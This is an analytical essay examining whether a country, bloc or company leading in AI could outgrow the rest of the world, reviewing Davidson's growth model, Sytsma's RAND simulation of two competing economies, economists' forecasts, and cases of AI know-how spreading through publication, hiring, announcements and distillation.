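Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative, whether the country that leads in AI could pull away through economic growth alone. It would not have to attack anyone or break any international rules. (RAND has simulated a similar contest with a model of two competing economies.)

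In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same, so if the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's now, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects AGI to end this pattern once it has automated both physical and mental work. At present, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI, it could spend that output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them, so the growth rate would rise.

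He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that a country's growth rate is k times its output, which means that a country twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the leader begins by growing 2 percent a year and the follower 1 percent.

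| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 20% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

In year 50 the leader's output becomes infinite, while the follower's reaches 2, which is where the leader started. The follower is always exactly fifty years behind, but as in the lead-time argument, the gap in output widens because growth keeps speeding up.

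No real economy can have infinite output, so the equation can apply only until technology reaches its limits. After that the leader stops growing, and the follower catches up fifty years later.

The widening also depends on larger economies growing faster. If both countries instead added 0.04 to their output every year, their outputs would rise from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3 after fifty years. The leader, which began twice as large, would then be only a third larger.

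If two countries follow the same growth path but one is some years behind, the leader's economy is larger by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's and both are growing at 3 percent, which puts the leader about fourteen years ahead. If output later doubled every two years, fourteen years would be seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as the follower's.

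By the same rule, one of Aschenbrenner's forecasts looks too strong. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade the leaders' economies would dwarf the followers'. But at 30 percent a year, a follower two years behind on the same path would have an economy about 59 percent as large as the leader's. The leader would get much further ahead only if the follower's growth failed to speed up, or if growth rose far above 30 percent.

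### Trade and foreign production

Davidson's basic model treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade freely behave more like one economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, it would be a country of size 1 facing a bloc of size 3. With k = 0.01, the bloc's output would become infinite after 33 years, when American output would have risen only to 1.5. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own.

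Davidson thinks AI could take a country past that threshold. He cites Britain as a precedent, since its share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would go from 25 percent of world output to about 72 percent. The same relative growth would take China from 20 percent to two-thirds. The analogy is loose, because Britain's rise took 400 years, Britain never came near producing half of world output, and the United States had overtaken it before 1900.

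A bloc could reach half of world output sooner. By Forethought's figures, the United States produces about 25 percent of world output, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Together they produce 50.5 percent, so the bloc would fall below half if any member left. A bare majority would also give the bloc little advantage for a long time. In Davidson's model, a bloc that started with 50.5 percent would have to grow about fiftyfold before it was twice as large as the rest of the world.

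No country makes everything it needs. In chipmaking, for example, several countries each carry out steps that no other country can. Davidson considers a case in which trade ends suddenly and every country's output falls to a third of its earlier level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, and if its output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about nineteen months. The leader might avoid this loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or by using the threat of withdrawal to get terms that kept it ahead.

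He isn't convinced by this objection, but his answer assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 percent of world output and its output falls by two-thirds, while the output of the other countries, which can still trade with one another, falls by only one-third. The leader's share of world output drops to about 43 percent, and in the model it would then fall behind.

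### Why copying is the strongest objection

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument, because followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed.

A government that wanted to stop this would have to act against the interests of its own companies. When an American company sells an advanced product abroad, both it and the buyer gain, and American output rises. But the buyer's country also learns something about how to make the product, so America's share of future world output may fall, which the company has no reason to consider. To grow faster than the rest of the world, the government would have to forbid many sales that make the country richer, and Chinese companies would gain those customers.

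The location of factories makes this harder still. An American AI might design a much better robot, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Davidson describes American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build robots with German machines. Those robots could then build the next generation there. If several American AI companies compete for the work, the German companies may keep most of the profit. The German government can also tax economic activity on its territory.

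How much copying limits a leader's advantage depends on how long copying takes compared with how fast output grows. If followers copy everything after one year and output doubles every thirty years, the leader's output is about 2 percent larger than theirs. If output doubled every month, the same delay would make the leader's output about 4,000 times as large as theirs. If the delay shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the leader's advantage would stay at about 2 percent.

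Kokotajlo expects the delay to shrink much less than the doubling time. He replies to Davidson that people take months to dissect a product and work out how to make it, and by then the leader will have replaced it. He also thinks a fully automated research programme would leak less. It would have no employees who knew its secrets, a foreign government couldn't place a human spy on its staff, and the developer could stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop a whole industry of people. The most advanced developer would also be the best at defending itself from hackers.

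Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought that selling and publishing had probably spread more technology than either. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with clues. This argument holds only if the followers have good AI of their own. Kokotajlo imagined a leader with superintelligence and followers without it, and Davidson conceded that a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion could leave the followers too far behind to copy in time. He added that AI progress must eventually slow. The followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and might catch up if the industrial expansion still had years left.

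Automation makes leaks rarer but the worst leak more damaging, because a spy who copied the files of an automated researcher would get the kind of know-how that China's engine makers needed decades to acquire. Situational Awareness warns that China could steal such a system and, with enough chips, start its own intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore most convincing for a developer that has stopped selling its best systems and has very good security. As long as several companies sell access to their best systems, Davidson's view seems closer to the truth.

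Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he is unsure whether anyone would attempt this. Many Americans would dislike a policy that made everyone poorer, including themselves, to shut out other democracies. He thinks two groups are more likely to try. One is a small faction that has seized power in the United States and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. The other, which he thinks is more likely, is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

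### What allies would have to fear

If a bloc shuts out its rivals, some of its members could later shut out the rest in the same way. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine, but then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on until two were left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

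He finds this interesting but doubts that it would stop a determined group. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, because no smaller group inside it would have a similar cause to unite around. Members might also use AI to make binding promises, or accept the risk. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

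American allies would still have some reason to worry. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces 49.5 percent of the American-led bloc's output, so it would have a majority with any one partner and could do without the others. A shared belief in democracy might reassure the allies, but they would have to trust every future American government to hold it.

### Resources in space

Economic growth might also give a country control of resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could in principle have an economy far larger than everyone else's combined. Forethought treats this argument as separate from the one about accelerating growth.

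Taking resources in space works best as a way of making a temporary lead permanent. A country might reach 90 percent of world output through a technological lead, but the others would catch up once technology reached its limits. If the country had meanwhile taken 90 percent of the solar system's usable energy, the others together would have only a ninth as much, even with equal technology.

Whether space could create a dominant country in the first place is less clear. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. To increase its share, it would need a large advantage from arriving first, and Davidson leaves open whether there is one. Rivals would see the danger and might interfere while the leader's launch sites and factories were still on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from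 claiming territory in space, though a country this far ahead might ignore it.

### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson says he thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need to gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines, buildings and vehicles, before a competitor caught up.

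The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, by Davidson's rough estimate. No company could buy half of that, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them, they would have to double about every month to pass $400 trillion in nine months, since nine doublings would bring them to $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, the $1 trillion would grow to less than $1.7 trillion in nine months, and would take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion even if nobody else built anything.

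Davidson later came to think the company's chances were somewhat better. He decided that the nine months should start after the burst of AI progress that follows AGI, when the company would have much better systems to design its machines. He would still bet against the company, because an essential supplier might demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with a competitor.

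A company has one advantage over a country in that it can refuse any sale that would help others copy its technology. But its own government is still the larger obstacle, because officials would have strong security reasons to step in before the company acquired so much industrial capacity.

### Why most economists expect slower growth

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists to forecast American growth, and the median forecast was 2.5 percent a year. It also asked for forecasts under a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can work in any factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and their median growth forecast under it was only 3.5 percent. They were much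 less sure of that figure, with 80 percent ranges for 2050 running from 1 to 7 percent.

The 14 percent may be out of date, because AI has advanced quickly since the survey ended in February 2026. This is a limited problem, since Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons: electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Some respondents also doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, since none ever has.

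The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, collected other forecasts of how much AI would add to output in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Most cover about ten years and predict a total gain of between about 1 and 45 percent, which is less than 4 percent a year even at the top of the range. Nearly all of them assume that AI replaces only some human labour. The exception is a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent a year or more. The Council mostly left that possibility out, so the forecasts are of little use for predicting growth in the world Davidson describes.

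Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain how growth could stay slow even with extremely good AI. In their model, production requires many tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest. They call these tasks weak links. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs. Total output would rise by a factor of

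(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Mental work might account for a third of costs. With σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than 20 percent. The answer is very sensitive to σ, however. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

In their simulations, if automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

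Davidson avoids much of this problem by assuming that AGI automates physical work too. He and the economists therefore disagree partly about when the last bottlenecks will disappear. Until they do, a leader gains little from its head start. If two equal economies followed the computer-industry path, with one starting two years after the other, the leader's economy would be only about 20 percent larger in 2040.

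## Simulation: a model of two competing economies

In Davidson's growth model, a leader pulls away because a larger economy grows faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) looked for other ways a lead could reinforce itself. Better AI might help build still better AI, wider use of AI might improve it, and the income from AI might pay for more computers. If these effects outweigh the follower's efforts to catch up, the leader has a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the follower can no longer close the gap. This advantage is one of resources, and a leader might have it and still be unable to coerce anyone.

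### The three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them rather than the size of either. T is the gap in technology (how good each bloc's AI is), D is the gap in deployment (how much work each bloc has AI do), and H is the gap in hardware (the chips, data centres and electricity that run it). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year according to three equations:

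Change in T = φ + λT·T + β·min(D, H)

Change in D = ξ + ρ·T + λD·D − τ·max(D − H, 0)

Change in H = ψ + μ·Y + λH·H

Y is the gap in income. The other symbols are coefficients, which Sytsma drew at random from these ranges:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range | Evidence for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λT | How fast a technology lead shrinks (if negative) or widens itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates of AI speeding up AI research |
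| λD | How fast a deployment lead shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λH | How fast a hardware lead shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| β | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
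| μ | How much an income lead adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From present cloud spending to a wartime effort |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | None |

Diffusion enters the model mainly through λT. At −0.14, a technology lead would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The "min" and "max" terms represent hardware limits. A bloc learns only from AI it runs, so the leader learns nothing extra when its deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead, and τ then reduces the deployment lead.

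Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as machines and buildings:

Y = 0.3·K + 0.7·(T + D)

where K is the gap in capital. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, K equals T + D, and so does Y. If they respond slowly, K moves towards Y by 7 to 12 percent of the difference each year. Sytsma ran the model both ways and found that slow investment delays a widening of the income gap but can't prevent it when technology and deployment are already reinforcing each other.

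### When a lead shrinks

Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ fade to zero and the outcome depends on the other coefficients. Suppose hardware is plentiful, a technology lead shrinks by 15 percent a year (λT = −0.15), and a deployment lead shrinks by 20 percent a year (λD = −0.20).

A technology lead held at 1 adds ρ to the deployment lead each year. The deployment lead also shrinks by 20% a year, so it levels off at ρ/0.20. At that size, it adds β × ρ/0.20 to the technology lead each year. If this is less than the 0.15 that the technology lead loses each year, the technology lead shrinks, and the deployment lead follows. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the deployment lead levels off at 0.5 and adds only 0.05 a year to the technology lead, so the follower catches up. With both at 0.3, it levels off at 1.5 and adds 0.45 a year, so the gap widens.

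In general, a lead shrinks when λT is negative and

β·ρ < λT·λD

The left side is the strength of the feedback between using AI and improving it. The right side is the strength of the forces that close gaps, which is 0.03 in the example. If β and ρ are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, their product exceeds 0.03 about 86 percent of the time. The ranges chosen for these coefficients therefore favour a widening gap, and Sytsma says both coefficients have no empirical precedent.

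### Three ways for a lead to widen

In an intelligence explosion, λT is positive, so a technology lead reinforces itself however weak the other feedbacks are. The lead then grows faster than exponentially, because the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's and follower's technology itself grows exponentially. At λT = 0.1, a leader with technology 1.5 times as good as the follower's would have technology 20 times as good after twenty years. At λT = 0.25, the middle of the positive range, the ratio would reach about 10^26 in the same time.

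No real technology gap could be that large, so these equations can hold only for a limited time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied growth of the same form, which never becomes infinite at a finite date, unlike the hyperbolic growth in Davidson's Forethought essay. Ord argues that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time AI takes to produce its successor shrinks rapidly towards zero, and that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once that time can't get any shorter. Sytsma holds λT constant for twenty years, but acknowledges in a footnote that the gap would level off at a very large size if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind.

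The second route is the deployment flywheel. Here λT is negative, but people's use of AI generates data and experience that improve it, and the improvements lead to wider use. In Sytsma's example, all three leads would shrink by 20 percent a year on their own, and β and ρ are both 0.9. With unlimited hardware, the logarithmic gap would grow by about 70 percent a year. But deployment soon needs more hardware than is available, and the growth rate falls to about 15 percent.

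After that the lead depends on the third route, hardware reinvestment. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI on them, learns from running it, and earns more. With fast investment, the condition for this loop to widen a gap is

β·μ > λT·(λH + μ)

Suppose again that a technology lead shrinks by 15 percent a year and a hardware lead by 20 percent. If μ is 0.05, which corresponds to spending about 5 percent of national income on AI infrastructure, β must be above 0.45. If μ is 0.003, which Sytsma bases on the roughly $410 billion a year that the world was spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, β would have to be almost 10. The model limits β to 1, so the loop can't widen a lead at that level of spending. Even if learning from use is as strong as the model allows, spending would have to reach about 2.6 percent of income. Aschenbrenner's forecast of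 $1 trillion a year by 2027, which Sytsma cites, would be around that level for a large economy.

This route could matter even if everyone had equally good designs. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that matching a rival's models doesn't close the gap in how widely a country uses AI or how much hardware it has. He was responding to the many people who concluded that Chinese AI was catching up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

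### The 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations, drawing new coefficients for each. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with either fast or slow investment, which made eight groups of 500 runs. Sytsma recorded whether the lead would eventually shrink and whether the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. To go from parity to a hundredfold gap in twenty years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

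| Head start | Lead shrinks, fast investment | Lead shrinks, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The lead shrank in about a fifth of the runs, and the length of the head start made almost no difference to that share. In just over half the runs (2,024), the income gap reached a hundredfold. In the remaining 28 percent, the equations were unstable, so the lead would eventually grow, but slowly. Sytsma reports that the leader's income in these runs averaged only about 30 percent above the follower's in year twenty.

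An average draw gives the leader growth of 0.5 a year in both technology and deployment. With fast investment and no feedback or catching up, a three-month head start would make the leader's income about 28 percent higher than the follower's, which is close to the present difference between American and Chinese output by Davidson's figures. A two-year head start would make it about seven times the follower's, so the three-month runs are more informative for a contest between two great powers. Of those runs, 39 to 46 percent still reached a hundredfold gap.

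Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λT, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. Hardware reinvestment drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the deployment flywheel drove it in two. The flywheel was probably rare mainly because deployment almost always runs into a hardware limit first. Sytsma attributes its rarity to the narrow range of conditions it needs, but the flywheel condition itself is easy to meet. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. A few runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

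The 96 percent figure overstates how much an intelligence explosion contributed. Sytsma counted any run with a positive λT as an intelligence explosion, even if the value was so small that it hardly mattered. At a λT of 0.01, a logarithmic gap would take about seventy years to double, so any hundredfold gap in such a run must come mostly from the other feedbacks or the head start.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

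The most important choice in the simulation is the range for λT. Sytsma drew λT uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5 percent of the runs, or about 2,500 of 4,000. In those runs, Sytsma assumed that a technology lead widens itself, and the equations leave no way for it to shrink.

Readers with other views can reweight the results. About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λT reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of those with a negative λT. Someone who gave a self-widening lead a 10 percent chance, and accepted everything else in the model, should expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time. At a 90 percent chance, they should expect one about 70 percent of the time. The headline result of roughly half comes from where Sytsma placed the ends of the range, and there is no historical evidence for the upper end.

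RAND catalogues its *Decisive Economic Advantage* under exploratory modelling, a method used when nobody can assign credible probabilities to a model's inputs. In 2015 slides for IIASA, a research institute in Austria, Robert Lempert, who helped develop the method at RAND, described it as tracing what follows from different assumptions "without privileging any one set" of them. *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models* similarly treats each run as a what-if scenario. Used this way, the simulation is good evidence about which assumptions matter most, but the share of runs with a given outcome depends on how many scenarios of each kind the modeller chose to include.

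### How much leakage the result can stand

The upper end of the range for λT comes from a short calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that AI software improves as fast as if computing power were doubling every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Eth and Davidson thought that automating AI research might make this three to six times faster. Sytsma uses a factor of four, so the speed-up adds three times the original rate. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for a bloc's technology as a whole, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting advantage after the follower has copied what it can:

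0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.50. The half has some support in studies that credit algorithms with 40 to 60 percent of progress in frontier AI. The quarter, which represents everything the follower gains from publications, departing staff, spying and imitation, is an assumption.

Lowering that quarter shows how sensitive the model is to leaks. The table below gives the time it takes for the leader's technology to go from 1.5 times as good as the follower's to 100 times as good, without the deployment and hardware feedbacks.

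| Share of the speed-up the leader keeps | Result of the formula | Years to a hundredfold gap if the lead feeds on itself | Years if it grows at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.53 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 7.7 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 12 | 20 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 23 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 116 | 200 |

If the leader kept only 5 percent of its speed-up, this feedback alone would no longer produce a hundredfold gap within the twenty years. The formula can't give a negative number, so even severe leaks only slow the gap's growth. The lead would shrink only if the follower gained more from copying than the leader gained from automation. Sytsma allows for that separately by letting λT fall as low as −0.30.

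The last column is there because Sytsma seems to misapply the formula's result. The formula gives the difference between two growth rates. If the leader's technology improves 0.53 a year faster than the follower's, the gap widens by 0.53 a year whatever its size. In the model, however, λT multiplies the existing gap, so a logarithmic gap of 4 widens by about 2.1 a year. Correcting this would make large gaps, which matter most for reaching a hundredfold lead, widen more slowly and small gaps widen faster.

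A more serious problem is that the calculation applies only while the leader has automated AI research and the follower hasn't. Suppose the follower automated its own research two years later and got the same speed-up. In the steady version, the leader's technology would by then have gone from 1.5 times as good as the follower's to about 4.3 times as good, a 2.9-fold increase, and the ratio would stop growing. That would be a large lead, but a hundredfold lead would require the follower to go about eight years without automated research.

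The factor of four may be too high or too low. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was that AI already doubled coding speed. His evidence ranged from a trial that found a gain of 4 to 20 percent, which the testers thought was too low, to a survey of Anthropic's staff that found an average fourfold gain. Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, put the gain for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7 times. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than labour does. But these estimates are for AI that assists people, while the factor of four is for research that AI does on its own. With a factor of 1.7, Sytsma's formula would give 0.12.

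### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use to stop the leader from pulling away. The test included only runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, and the follower acted when the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research, makes hardware harder to get, and weakens the feedback from use and investment. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. Both policies reverse the direction of today's American chip controls, in which the leader restricts the follower.

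| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted, explosion runs | Hundredfold gap averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs where strong denial didn't prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years when there was an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years when there wasn't. Sytsma concludes that policies aimed at hardware and investment can't do much about an intelligence explosion, because they act on its results, not its cause.

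That conclusion partly reflects how weak Sytsma made the policies. Even strong denial lowers λT by only 0.06, and in an explosion run λT can be as high as 0.50. A cut of that size could turn λT negative only in runs where it started below 0.06. A follower that stole the leader's model files or sabotaged its research computers might lower it much more. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a follower can't counter an intelligence explosion. The 92.8 percent figure for the other runs is also weak, because it comes from only about eighty cases.

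Sytsma also found that when the follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts, and presents this as a warning about the danger of waiting rather than as advice. In explosion runs, strong denial averted about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acted soon enough, twice as many as when it waited for a fivefold gap. In the other runs, strong denial worked almost as well after a moderate delay. A real follower would struggle to act early because it wouldn't know whether a small gap would grow. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would also need to control something the leader couldn't replace.

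### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of people never limits output. This removes the weak links that Jones and Tonetti expect to hold growth back. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible. But while people still do much of the work, a lead in deployment adds less to income, and every feedback that passes through deployment is weaker. Sytsma did not rerun the 4,000 cases with the relaxed assumption, so nobody knows how many would still reach a hundredfold gap.

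The model also treats hardware as one quantity that a bloc can build more of as its income rises. In reality, chips, data centres and power plants have different bottlenecks, and some of the necessary machines come from a single foreign company. No supplier in the model can refuse to sell to the leader. The blocs do not trade with each other, so the leader loses nothing if the follower's economy falls behind.

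The model has no third countries, alliances or wars, so a follower facing a hundredfold gap can't join forces with others, seize the leader's factories or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Sytsma also assumes that both blocs stay in control of their AI, and leaves open whether an economic advantage would bring military or political dominance.

The follower can't overtake the leader, because the leader starts level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, and the equations keep every gap from falling below zero. Sytsma's summary suggests that China might gain an advantage through large-scale deployment and construction without having the best models. The 4,000 runs don't test this, because none of them puts one bloc ahead in technology and the other ahead in deployment. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulated the United States and China with a different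 kind of model, in which many separate agents interact. The United States kept a stable lead while AI only assisted people. Once AI agents produced things on their own, output depended more on the number and capability of each country's agents, and China gained ground because both were rising quickly there.

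## Documents and cases: how science and know-how leave a country

Nobody has measured how much of a lead in AI leaks away, so Sytsma had to assume a figure. But companies' papers, court cases and export rules show how knowledge of AI crosses borders and what a follower still lacks once it has that knowledge.

### Publication

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google also released code for the transformer. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later, and Chinese companies have also used it to build their own language models.

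To build a large model, readers of the paper still needed chips, a huge collection of text, and engineers who could keep a training run going on thousands of chips at once. These requirements grew with the models, so although more and more developers had the same starting point, few could afford to build the most advanced models. Google lost more from publishing than the United States did. By early 2023, Google was hurrying to compete with ChatGPT, which came from another American company.

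Leading American companies have since become more secretive. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

### People who move

In AI, tacit knowledge includes how a training run behaves shortly before it goes wrong. Chinese companies have hired researchers with such experience from American laboratories. Wu Yonghui, who had worked at Google for about 17 years, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. A researcher who moves leaves behind the old employer's computers, data and colleagues, and knowledge of its current projects soon goes out of date.

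China also depends less than it once did on students who return from abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people who had written papers for the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Those researchers with American experience may have contributed more than their share, but DeepSeek could have assembled most of its team even if American universities had admitted no Chinese students.

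### Learning that something is possible

A follower can learn from a product without seeing inside it, as the Soviet government did from Hiroshima. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also published graphs showing that o1 improved with more of this training and more time to think. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

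DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. The full version, R1, followed on 20 January 2025. By DeepSeek's figures, it scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. DeepSeek's paper described a fairly simple method of giving the model problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding correct answers. With this training alone, an early version went from 15.6 to 71 percent on the same competition. Mark Chen, who helped lead OpenAI's research, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

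After o1 came out, DeepSeek knew that large-scale reinforcement learning worked, which probably saved it a lot of searching. But it had published its own reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and it was already building a strong base model on 2,048 Nvidia chips. A developer with neither could have done little with the same announcement. A well-prepared follower therefore needed the four months between o1 and R1, and most followers would need longer.

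In September 2026 a rumour had a similar effect in mathematics. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. On 1 September they put a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 AI agents then took some 88 hours to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity (roughly, a point where the solution stops making sense) in finite time.

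The agents' approach came from open mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed it, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. If he is right, OpenAI had a hint about how to solve the problem as well as a reason to try. Few others could have used the hint, because the work took about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century for a single agent, and cost millions of dollars.

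### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can pay to use a model can try distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to turn Meta's small LLaMA model into a chatbot called Alpaca.

Early copies of ChatGPT were worse than they looked. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had picked up its style and improved little on tasks their examples didn't cover. Starting from a better base model helped much more than collecting more answers.

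Copying worked-out reasoning seems to do more. DeepSeek took a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME problems, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, without R1's help. Copying this way still requires a capable model to start from and a better model that someone has already built.

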